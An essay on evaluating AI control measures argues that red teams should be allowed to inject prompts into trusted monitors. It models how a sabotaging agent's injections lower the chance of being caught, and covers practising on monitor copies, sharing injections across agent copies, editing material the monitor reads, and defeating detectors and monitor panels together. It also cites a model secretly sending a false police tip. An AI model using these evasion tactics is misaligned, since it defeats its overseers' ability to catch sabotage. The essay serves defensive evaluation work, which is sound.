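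Warnings in the instructions were the most effective defence for the agents in *INFUSE*, but they did not help these judges. With the warning, the attack success rate on translation tasks was about 62%, two percentage points higher than without it. Breaking up the text before the judge read it cut the rate to 16.79%, but judges then kept only about 30% of their normal usefulness on honest answers. Differences in models, attacks and wording could explain why warnings helped in one study and not in the other, but a defence that works for an agent may still fail when the same model is used as a monitor.

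### How far weaker means easier

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers' training methods. The success rates below are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tests differ. A number such as 12B gives a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Source and family | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 1.3% | Opus: 0.5% |
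| Schneier on Security, Claude 5 | Sonnet: 5.9% | Opus: 2.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 3 | 12B: 18.7% | 27B: 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 | 3B: 29.9% | 8B: 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 14B: 20.9% | 32B: 25.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 | Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |
| *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge*, JudgeLM | 7B: 76.7% | 13B: 62.3% |

The less capable model was easier to hijack in five of the seven pairs. As a cautious default, operators who take a monitor from the agent's own family should therefore expect it to be somewhat easier to hijack than the agent until tests show otherwise. Across families, capability is almost useless for predicting how easily a model can be hijacked. Some of the strongest judges in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge* had among the highest rates of altered scores, with 82.82% for GPT-5 and 92.10% for gpt-oss-120B, compared with 62.26%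 for JudgeLM-13B.

Age may matter as much as size. In the browser tests that VentureBeat describes, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. Operators who trust a model partly because it is old may be choosing one trained before its developer learned how to make models resist recent injections.

### Why a hijack rate is not a rate of turned verdicts

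The success rates for agents could understate the danger to a monitor, because an attack on an agent counts as a success only if the agent takes the harmful action and hides it well enough in its reply to the user. An attack on a monitor only has to lower the score the monitor gives. In the competition, about 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, and about 53% of those also hid it well enough, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the share that hid the action was only 24%, so its total of 0.5% implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced the action.

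They could also overstate it. A monitor is instructed to look for suspicious behaviour, and an attempt to influence it is itself suspicious. A failed injection may therefore draw attention to sabotage that the monitor would otherwise have missed, whereas participants in the competition lost nothing when an attempt failed.

The same model may be hijacked at a different rate when it runs in different software. Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some would have failed on a second try in the original software too, since many successful attacks in the competition did not work reliably when repeated on the same model. Still, moving a model from one coding tool to another is a much smaller change than using it as a monitor instead of an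 agent.

Attack success rates on AI judges are a closer guide to monitors, but an attack can change a score without changing the verdict. Attacks altered GPT-5's scores in 82.82% of cases, but the average adjusted change was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an injection lowers the monitor's suspicion score by 12 points out of 100, and the company's 20 review places go to actions that score 75 or more. A sabotaged edit that would have scored 80 falls to 68 and escapes review, while one that would have scored 95 falls to 83 and an engineer still reads it.

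A monitored agent also has an easier goal than someone attacking a judge. Tests of judges often require the attacked answer to beat its rivals, and in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge* this generally became harder as the number of rivals grew. The agent only needs to keep its action out of the top 20, which leaves 980 places in a ranking of 1,000 actions. To measure injectability, evaluators therefore have to run injections against the monitor with its real instructions and review budget, and count how many harmful actions drop out of the queue.

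## What the red team should be allowed to do

What the red team may know and do affects how many harmful actions its injections keep out of the review queue. A red team that has to pick an injection from an old list will usually do worse than one that has practised on the company's own monitor. Unless evaluators write down what they allowed, readers can't tell which agents the safety estimate covers.

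Security researchers call such a written statement a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a threat model for a machine-learning system should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. Suppose the software company announces that its monitor catches 80% of sabotage. A critic uses the monitor's instructions to cut that to 30%, and the company replies that a real agent would never see those instructions. Nobody can say whether the critic has refuted the claim, because the company never specified what it assumed the agent would know.

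In the company's case, the agent's goal is to get a sabotaged edit into the product without an engineer reading it. Its knowledge might include the monitor's model, instructions and review budget. Its capabilities include where it can write text, how often it can try, and what it learns from each attempt. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says researchers should state the defence's configuration, the model version, the number of queries and what the attacker observes. It also says that testing one fixed attack can't support claims about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

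A good specification also lists what the attacker may not do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attackers the defence's explanations or full responses as feedback. They may not reuse what they learned on one page when they attack another, alter individual pixels, or take over the user's browser. From this list, a reader can see that the results don't cover an attacker who learns from page to page. US agencies advised in October 2026 that monitors be red-teamed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but a company that reports doing this should also report what its red team was allowed to do.

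### Why the red team should be able to inject

Written out as premises, the argument for allowing injections is short:

1. Evaluators claim to report how often the safeguards catch the agent's strongest attack.
2. The monitor reads text that the agent writes, and such text can turn its verdict.
3. The agent may know that a monitor reads its work, and may know something about that monitor.
4. So a red team that may not use injections plays a weaker adversary than the agent could be, and its result can make the safeguards look better than they are.

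An evaluator can avoid the conclusion by making a narrower claim, such as that the monitor catches 80% of sabotage by agents that never try to influence it. That would be a valid finding, but the company would then need evidence that its own agent won't try to influence the monitor, and people run control evaluations because they can't yet establish what an agent intends.

Tests of AI judges suggest that text the agent writes can often change the monitor's verdict, although few researchers have tested models in the monitor's exact role.

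It is less certain how much the agent knows about the monitor. Companies such as OpenAI have published accounts of their monitoring, and models learn from public text. A coding agent might also come across the monitor's settings in the code it works on. Some agents won't know the monitor's exact instructions, but an evaluator who claims to cover the strongest attack needs evidence before assuming that the agent doesn't know them.

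Allowing injections also has little downside if the monitor is robust, because the red team doesn't have to use them. Adding attacks with injections to the set the red team can choose from can't raise the lowest catch rate in that set. If every injection fails or backfires, the best attack is still one without an injection, and the safety estimate stays the same. In practice, a red team with limited time may search the larger set less thoroughly, so evaluators should keep the best attack without an injection in the comparison.

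Weak test attacks can make a monitor look much better than it is. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the researchers produced the attacks.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had to decide what to assume an enemy knows long before AI researchers did. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Armies had begun to use the telegraph, and an enemy could capture codebooks on the battlefield. Cryptographers now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret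 that its users can quickly replace.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, saying that evaluators should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input can meet both conditions. A fixed random number that the system adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

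Some of a monitor's secrets meet these conditions better than others. If engineers read a random 1% of actions regardless of score, the agent can know the percentage without knowing which actions they will read, and the company can draw a new sample every day. The monitor's instructions meet the conditions less well. The company can rewrite them quickly, but new instructions can change the monitor's injectability, so the company would have to test the monitor again. An agent that sees many verdicts may also infer roughly what the instructions contain. The choice of model is even harder to replace, since the company may trust only two or three models.

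*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, argues that a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker query the defended model and know its architecture and training algorithm. If the company's monitor runs on a model that anyone can download, any outsider with a suitable computer has that knowledge and access.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

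An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Random testing is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for the failing input may find it and then use it every time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) shows how much adaptation can change the results for language models. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

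Two of the defences rely on how the prompt presents the user's task and the outside text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

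Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, which, much like a monitor, read text and return a verdict on it. The adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attackers could see each detector's verdict and confidence. Most of these detectors were small classifiers, so the figures don't transfer directly to a language model that follows detailed instructions.

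Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their attack success rates therefore don't reliably predict how often an agent with little time and equipment would succeed. They are much better evidence that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail against a determined attacker.

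Other studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the difference varied. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues got past all eight injection defences they tested, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

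That study also tested MetaSecAlign, and adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 50% of the time against any of the defences that did best on its fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues measured a much higher rate, 96%, but the models and attackers differed, so the two figures don't conflict. "We tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore too vague for a specification, because readers also need to know how many attempts the attackers had and what they could see.

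### A ladder of affordances

Evaluators can rank the red team's permissions from least to most permissive, starting with sabotage that uses no injection. The table shows when each permission is realistic and what evidence would justify withholding it.

| The red team may | Realistic if | Evidence for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide sabotage, but use no injection | The agent doesn't try to influence the monitor, or can't | None needed, since this is the baseline |
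| Use a fixed set of known injections | The agent has met published injections in training or can look them up | Software keeps the agent's wording away from the monitor, and the red team can't get any through |
| Know the monitor's model and instructions | The agent can read them in the company's files, or the company has published them | The red team searches from the agent's position and can't find or infer them |
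| Practise against a copy | Anyone can download or rent the model, or the agent can run models itself | The red team can't reach the model, or a close relative of it, from the agent's position |
| See live verdicts | Blocked edits, engineers' questions or logs reveal what the monitor flagged | The red team can't guess verdicts better than chance from what the agent sees |
| Make many attempts and share results between copies of the agent | The company runs many copies that use the same files, messages or memory | The red team can't pass information from one copy to another |
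| Write into other material the monitor reads | The monitor also reads logs, tickets or documents that the agent can edit | Software blocks the agent from changing that material, and the red team can't get round the block |

The ladder is only roughly ordered. An agent might see live verdicts without having a copy of the monitor, or edit the monitor's reference documents without knowing its instructions. A specification should therefore state each permission separately instead of giving only a position on the ladder.

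A fixed set of injections takes few resources to run and lets evaluators compare monitors on identical attacks, but evaluators should not stop there. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, limits its claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. It also reports an automated adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Evaluators who fail with one automated tool should likewise not count the failure in the monitor's favour, and should try another method.

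Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on MELON, a defence that depends partly on attackers not knowing one of its prompts. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge. If the company's instructions really are secret, the red team's results without them are worth having, but the company shouldn't expect secrecy alone to make up for a weak monitor.

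Practice against a copy and feedback from live verdicts both let the red team improve an injection by trial and error. A failed attempt on a copy carries little risk for the agent, but one on the real monitor may lead an engineer to look at the sabotage. The amount of information the agent gets also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's parameters, those who can see its numerical scores, and those who see only its final output. An agent that can download the monitor's model has the parameters, while one that only notices which edits the engineers reject gets a much weaker signal. An agent with no copy of the right model may practise on a related one, although attacks transfer unevenly between models.

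#### More attempts and shared results

Attackers can do much better with more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. Attacks on it succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could query it 150 times and 34% of the time at the largest budget. The attackers also did better when they updated a shared record of strategies during the test, because they could use what had worked on earlier tasks on later ones. Copies of an agent that share a memory or a set of files could do something similar.

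The same study found that each defending model resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model became more capable. This matters for a trusted monitor because it is less capable than the agent it watches. A red team that uses an older model to write its injections may therefore underestimate what the agent could do.

In the public competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, though, so the attackers' skill may matter as much as the number of attempts.

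#### Other material the monitor reads

A monitor often reads more than the action it scores. The company might also give it the original task, a test log and a page describing which files are sensitive. If the agent can edit that page, it can influence the standard the monitor applies as well as the evidence it sees. The test log can check the agent's claims only if the agent couldn't have written it. Evaluators should list every source of text in the monitor's input and who can change each one.

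### Would the red team be too strong?

A company might complain that no real agent would have all these permissions, and the literature offers some support for this. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew more than most real attackers would. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that practical limits on cost make tests more realistic. Carlini and colleagues also want reasonable limits, since an attacker without any could alter the model's parameters, which no defence of this kind would survive.

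Giving the red team abilities the agent lacks can lead the company to make a bad decision based on the result. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of sabotage when the red team knows the monitor's instructions, and 35% when the red team can also practise on a copy of the monitor. If the agent has no way to practise, a company that sees only the 35% figure may abandon a useful monitor or spend money on the wrong fix.

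But the complaint is about reporting only the figure from the stronger test. The company can answer it by reporting both figures, so it doesn't justify leaving the stronger test out. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that holds against attackers with full knowledge also holds against those with less, but success against poorly informed attackers doesn't show that a defence will hold against better-informed ones.

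The red team may also be weaker than the agent in ways that its permissions don't show. On a selected set of tasks and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. A company that had used only the automated attack would have overestimated its defences. Extra permissions can partly make up for a red team's lack of skill or time, though nobody knows how much extra permission is needed to offset a given shortfall.

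### Wouldn't injections be easy to spot?

An agent that writes to its monitor may expose itself. Some injections are blatant, and an engineer who reads one has good reason to investigate everything the agent has done.

Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that beat the detectors were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless texts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests attacks whose visible instructions hide their purpose.

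Even a blatant injection exposes the agent only if someone reads it. With a 2% review budget, the engineers rely on the monitor to choose what they read, and a successful injection keeps the action out of their queue. They might still find the injection in a random check or a later search of the logs. Dziemian and colleagues consider the logs of AI agents too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, but a company could use software to search them for known injections.

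The objection is stronger for failed injections, since these may draw attention to the sabotage. Evaluators should measure this effect, which they can do only if they let the red team inject. If the effect is large, the red team will find that injecting hurts its attacks more than it helps and will stop doing it.

### Wouldn't the company notice the practice?

Practising against a copy of the monitor takes computing power and perhaps thousands of queries. A company that records every use of its models might notice an agent repeatedly sending the same sabotaged edit to a monitor.

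The company might notice the traffic, but the traffic could also look ordinary. If the company builds AI products, its coding agent may have good reason to run models thousands of times a day. The company also has to be watching, and OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

An agent's unauthorised action can go unnoticed for weeks. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, cites Anthropic as saying that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that nobody detected it for 72 days. This single case had nothing to do with practising injections, and it doesn't show how often unauthorised actions go unnoticed.

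The company also has to discover the practice early enough, because after two months the agent may already have used the injection. Evaluators who want to rely on detection should have the red team practise injections from the agent's position and check whether the company raises the alarm before the red team has a working injection.

### When to withhold an affordance

The replies to these objections all suggest that evaluators should withhold an affordance only where a separate, tested measure prevents the agent from having it, and that they should report the safety estimate at several levels of affordances. A measure is separate if it would still work after an injection had changed the monitor's verdict, and tested if people have seriously tried and failed to get around it.

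Some evidence suggests that defences outside the model hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine ways to protect secrets in a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked the model's response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the success rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence (3/15,000) for that attacker and task.

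Ordinary code can't do the monitor's job, because nobody has a simple rule for recognising sabotage. But it can enforce many of the limits in the ladder, such as which files the agent can read, which servers it can reach and whether its copies can exchange messages. *Beyond Pattern Matching* makes the related point that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties the attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where each piece of text came from.

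If the company keeps the monitor's instructions in the same code repository as its product, the agent can read them, so the red team should have them too. If the company moves the instructions to a server that the agent can't reach, and a red team working from the agent's position fails to get them, the company can base its main estimate on attacks made without them. It should still report an estimate for a red team that has the instructions, because that estimate will apply if they leak. The difference between the two estimates also shows how much safety depends on keeping the instructions secret.

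Testing at several permission levels takes a lot of work, since each may need its own search for attacks. Evaluators can save effort by starting with the most permissive level. If the monitor does well enough there, they have less need to test attackers with fewer permissions, who can't do better unless the first search missed something. If the monitor does badly, they can remove permissions one at a time to learn which restriction helps most.

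The rule is hard to apply to what the agent already knows. A company can move a file out of the agent's reach, but it can't easily check whether the agent learned about the monitor in training. Applied strictly, the rule would give the red team any information that the training data might have contained, and some companies will find that excessive. They could instead write new instructions for the monitor after the agent's training has ended and keep them out of its reach. A red team could then test whether the agent can get to them.

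## How hijacking the monitor changes the safety estimate

If the red team is allowed to use prompt injection, its strongest attack may be to change the monitor's verdict. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how far the safety estimate then falls. The numbers for the software company below are illustrative and were not measured on a real deployment.

### Four probabilities and one choice

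The company's engineers read the 20 highest-scoring actions out of 1,000 each day. Let them also read another 20 that a program picks at random, whatever the monitor's scores. Four probabilities then describe what happens to a sabotaged edit:

- **d** is the chance that the company catches the edit when the agent tries no injection. Take d = 0.90.
- **e** is the chance that the company catches it when the agent tries an injection and the injection fails. Take e = 0.95, slightly more than d, because a failed injection may draw attention to the edit.
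- **q** is the chance that the injection turns the monitor's verdict, which keeps the edit out of the scored queue.
- **r** is the chance that an engineer reads the edit whatever the verdict. The random check gives r = 0.02.

If the agent injects, the injection fails with probability 1 − q, and the company then catches the edit with probability e. With probability q the injection works, and only the random check is left, which catches the edit with probability r. Adding the two cases gives:

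P(caught, with injection) = (1 − q)e + qr

But the agent doesn't have to inject. It can hide the sabotage in the code alone and face probability d. An agent that wants to avoid being caught will choose whichever option has the lower probability, so:

safety estimate = min(d, (1 − q)e + qr)

| q | Chance of being caught if the agent injects | Safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
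| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 0.9 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

In the first two rows, injecting would make the agent easier to catch, so it doesn't inject. In the remaining rows, each extra percentage point of q lowers the estimate by 0.93 points (e − r). Published attack success rates against AI judges cover most of the range in the table, so none of these rows is unrealistic.

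In the formula, q is the chance that the injected text determines the verdict. This is a simplification, because q includes edits that the monitor would have missed anyway, and an injection can't change the verdict on those.

### When injecting pays

Injecting pays when (1 − q)e + qr is less than d. Rearranging gives:

q > (e − d)/(e − r) = 0.05/0.93 ≈ 5.4%

An injection that works one time in eighteen is therefore about as good for the agent as hiding the sabotage without an injection. The threshold is low because the company catches most sabotage anyway, so a failed injection adds little risk. Even if the company caught every edit with a failed injection (e = 1), the threshold would only rise to 0.10/0.98, or about 10%. If failed injections drew no extra attention (e = d), any injection that sometimes worked would help the agent.

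The threshold is much higher for a monitor that misses a lot of ordinary sabotage. With d = 0.50 and the other numbers unchanged, injecting helps the agent only if q is above 48%. At q = 40%, the agent does better by hiding the sabotage. If the company then improves the monitor to d = 0.90 but q stays at 40%, the agent switches to injecting and the estimate rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. Most of the improvement in accuracy is lost because the monitor did not also become more robust to injection.

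The injection with the highest q isn't always the best one for the agent, because a blatant injection may be easier to catch when it fails. For example, the company catches the agent 41% of the time with a blatant injection (q = 0.60, e = 0.99) but 37% of the time with a subtle one (q = 0.55, e = 0.80). A red team should therefore choose the injection that gets the agent caught least often, even if another one changes the verdict more often.

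The formula also treats every way of being caught as equally bad for the agent. Engineers might take a flaw alone for an honest mistake, but a flaw next to an injection is hard to explain that way. If being caught with an injection were twice as bad for the agent, it would inject only when its chance of being caught was below 0.45, which requires a q above 54%. Evaluators have no good way to measure how much this difference affects an agent's choice, so a cautious estimate assumes that it has no effect.

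The agent can raise q by practising. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a defence that fails more often as the attack is repeated, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". Opus 4.5's failure rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If a monitor had the same rates and the agent could make its failed attempts on a copy of the monitor, the safety estimate would be 0.90, 0.64 and 0.36 respectively.

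### When the estimate collapses

The estimate collapses when it falls to the level that would hold without the monitor. In the example, that level is 0.02, because only the random check would remain. A collapse requires q to be close to 1. It also requires that only the monitor's score and the random check send actions to the engineers, and that no other check can stop the edit. At q = 0.9 the estimate is 0.113, which is above 0.02 but still so low that few companies would want to rely on it.

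A company can prevent a collapse without making the monitor harder to hijack. If a simple program sends every change to the login code to an engineer, then r = 1 for those changes, and an injection has no effect there. Automated tests also help if the agent can't alter them. If the tests catch 30% of sabotaged edits, independently of the random check, the floor rises from 0.02 to 1 − 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.31.

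A fully hijacked monitor can be slightly worse than no monitor. Without one, the engineers could randomly choose all 40 actions they review and catch 4% of sabotage. With a hijacked one, they spend half their time on 20 high-scoring actions that contain none of the agent's sabotage, and catch 2%. The larger harm comes from decisions the company makes because it believes the 0.90 figure. For example, it may let the agent work on payment systems, which it would never have allowed if it had known the chance of catching sabotage was 2%.

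### One injection that works on every action

An agent that sabotages five edits seems to give the company five chances to catch it. How much the extra chances raise the likelihood of catching it depends on whether the injections succeed independently or all together.

At q = 0.5, the company misses any given sabotaged edit with probability 1 − 0.485 = 0.515. If each injection succeeds or fails independently, the company misses all five edits with probability 0.515^5, or about 3.6%. Suppose instead that the agent uses one text that works on either all five edits or none, with equal probability. If it works, only the random check is left, and the company misses all five with probability 0.98^5, or about 0.90. If it fails, the company will almost certainly catch at least one. The overall chance of missing all five is therefore about 0.5 × 0.90, or 45%.

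In both cases, the safety estimate for a single action is 0.485 and the company catches an average of 2.4 of the five edits. An evaluator who reports only the single-action figure would miss a twelvefold difference in the chance that the agent gets all five edits past the company.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A nuclear plant may have several pumps for the same job, so that one can fail without causing an accident, but this doesn't help if one fault disables all of them. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists features that can make components fail together, such as a shared design, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. It describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing failed in two different kinds of pump, one driven by electric motors and the other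 by steam turbines.

The company's monitor uses the same model and the same instructions to read every action, so its checks on different actions have far more in common than two pumps do.

The beta-factor model, the simplest in the handbook, divides a component's failures into independent failures and failures from a shared cause that disables the whole group. β is the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause. The table applies this model to the five edits, keeping q at 0.5 for each.

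| Share of successful injections due to a common cause (β) | Chance that the company catches none of five edits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |

Even with a β of 0.1, the agent is twice as likely to get all five edits past the monitor. The model is crude because it leaves out injections that work on, say, three edits of five. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method that covers partial failures, but it needs data on how many components failed together in past events. Nobody has published comparable data for monitors.

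The closest evidence comes from attacks on agents, and it suggests a β between 0 and 1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a single injection that made Gemini 1.5 Flash violate its rules in 58% of the behaviours tested, and that worked on 33% of them against both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are old, and the researchers chose an unusually versatile text, but an agent looking for a text to reuse would also choose a versatile one. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of nearly identical texts that worked in about half of their scenarios.

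Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the earlier Opus 4.8, with thinking on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, but none succeeded in 17 of the scenarios. If a company's agent does much the same work every day, most of its actions could therefore be easy to attack, or hardly any could be.

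### What a separate detector adds

The company could add a detector, a program that looks only for injections and sends any action that contains one to an engineer. If it spots a share s of injection attempts, independently of the monitor, the chance of catching an agent that injects becomes:

s + (1 − s)[(1 − q)e + qr]

With s = 0.6 and q = 1, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.61. A detector that misses two in five injections would therefore raise the estimate from 0.02 to 0.61 without making the monitor any more robust. It would also raise the threshold at which injecting benefits the attacker from 5.4% to about 22%.

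These gains disappear if the detector and the monitor fail on the same injections. Suppose the agent has ten injections that always change the monitor's verdict, and the detector always spots six of them but never the other four. The detector's measured success rate is 60%, but an agent that knows which four get through will use one of them, and the estimate stays at 0.02. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the detector spots injections that beat the monitor when the agent chooses them to get past both.

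A detector built on a language model may well share the monitor's weaknesses. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) argues that such detectors inherit the vulnerabilities of the models they protect, citing an adaptive attack that defeated the detector DataSentinel every time. The paper proposes a rival method, which is an incentive to look for such cases, but the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues also defeated detectors and the models they protected at the same time.

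Results for deployed safeguards vary widely. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with an old set and 1.4% with an improved set. The old set stopped about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which could be chance, and the improved set stopped about 83%. Using these shares as s at q = 1 would give estimates of 0.07 and 0.83. A second layer can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, and a company has to test the two layers together to find out which.

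The benefit also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the coding test with 40 scenarios, Anthropic ran separate probes that flag text resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking on by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. The number of scenarios the attacker broke at least once fell by only 35%, from 23 to 15. The 35% reduction is more relevant for an agent that can practise on copies of both the monitor and the probes.

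Anthropic's system card also describes a second layer, which checks the model's outgoing actions, and says that an attack has to defeat both layers "independently". An attacker does have to get past both, but the layers' failures may not be statistically independent, because one text could defeat both.

Detectors also take up the engineers' time. If this one wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the engineers have about ten actions to read each day on top of their usual 40. If they don't have time for the extra ten, those will displace others from the queue, which lowers d.

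### Would more monitors help?

Instead of adding a detector, a company might add more monitors and send an action to the engineers if any monitor finds it suspicious. Research on panels of AI judges suggests that the extra monitors would help less than their number implies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

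Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Newer and more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

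Using monitors from different developers may not make their errors much more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34). But on their main test, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. This is a problem for a company that uses a small trusted model, because the second monitor with the most independent errors may be a leading model of the kind the company suspects.

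All these figures describe ordinary errors. Injections could increase the overlap, since an attacker can search for a text that works on every monitor in the panel. They could also reduce it, because a text tailored to one model often fails on another. There is little direct evidence, but in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker extracted every secret from models by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the check in ordinary application code prevented leaks, which suggests that the company should look for a second check that works differently rather than use another model for the same job.

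When a pump at a nuclear plant fails, operators test its twin and usually find that it works. The NRC handbook doesn't let analysts treat this as evidence that the two can't fail together, because shared failures are rare and most tests won't reveal them. A second monitor that passes a test on known injections may likewise still fail alongside the first. The danger is greater with monitors because, unlike pumps, they face an opponent looking for the rare shared fault. Evaluators should have the red team attack all the checks at once and count how often they all fail together.

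### How much random review can do

An injection can't affect a random check if the agent can't influence the selection and a person reads the selected actions. OpenAI's 5% sample goes to another model, so it meets the second condition only if that model passes what it finds to a person.

However, r can't exceed the share of actions the engineers have time to read. The company's engineers read 40 actions a day, so r is at most 0.04. To reach that limit, they would have to abandon the scored queue, and the company would then catch only 4% of sabotage even without prompt injection. To raise r to 0.50, the engineers would have to read 500 randomly chosen actions a day, and the agent would then save the company little work.

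The company can concentrate its random checks on the actions that could do the most harm. If 100 of the 1,000 daily actions touch sensitive files, drawing all 20 random checks from those 100 gives r = 0.20 for them and r = 0 for the rest. A program has to identify the sensitive files by a fixed rule, because an injection could also manipulate a choice based on the monitor's judgement. An agent that learns the rule can move its sabotage to other files, so concentrating the checks makes sense only if sabotage there would do much less damage.

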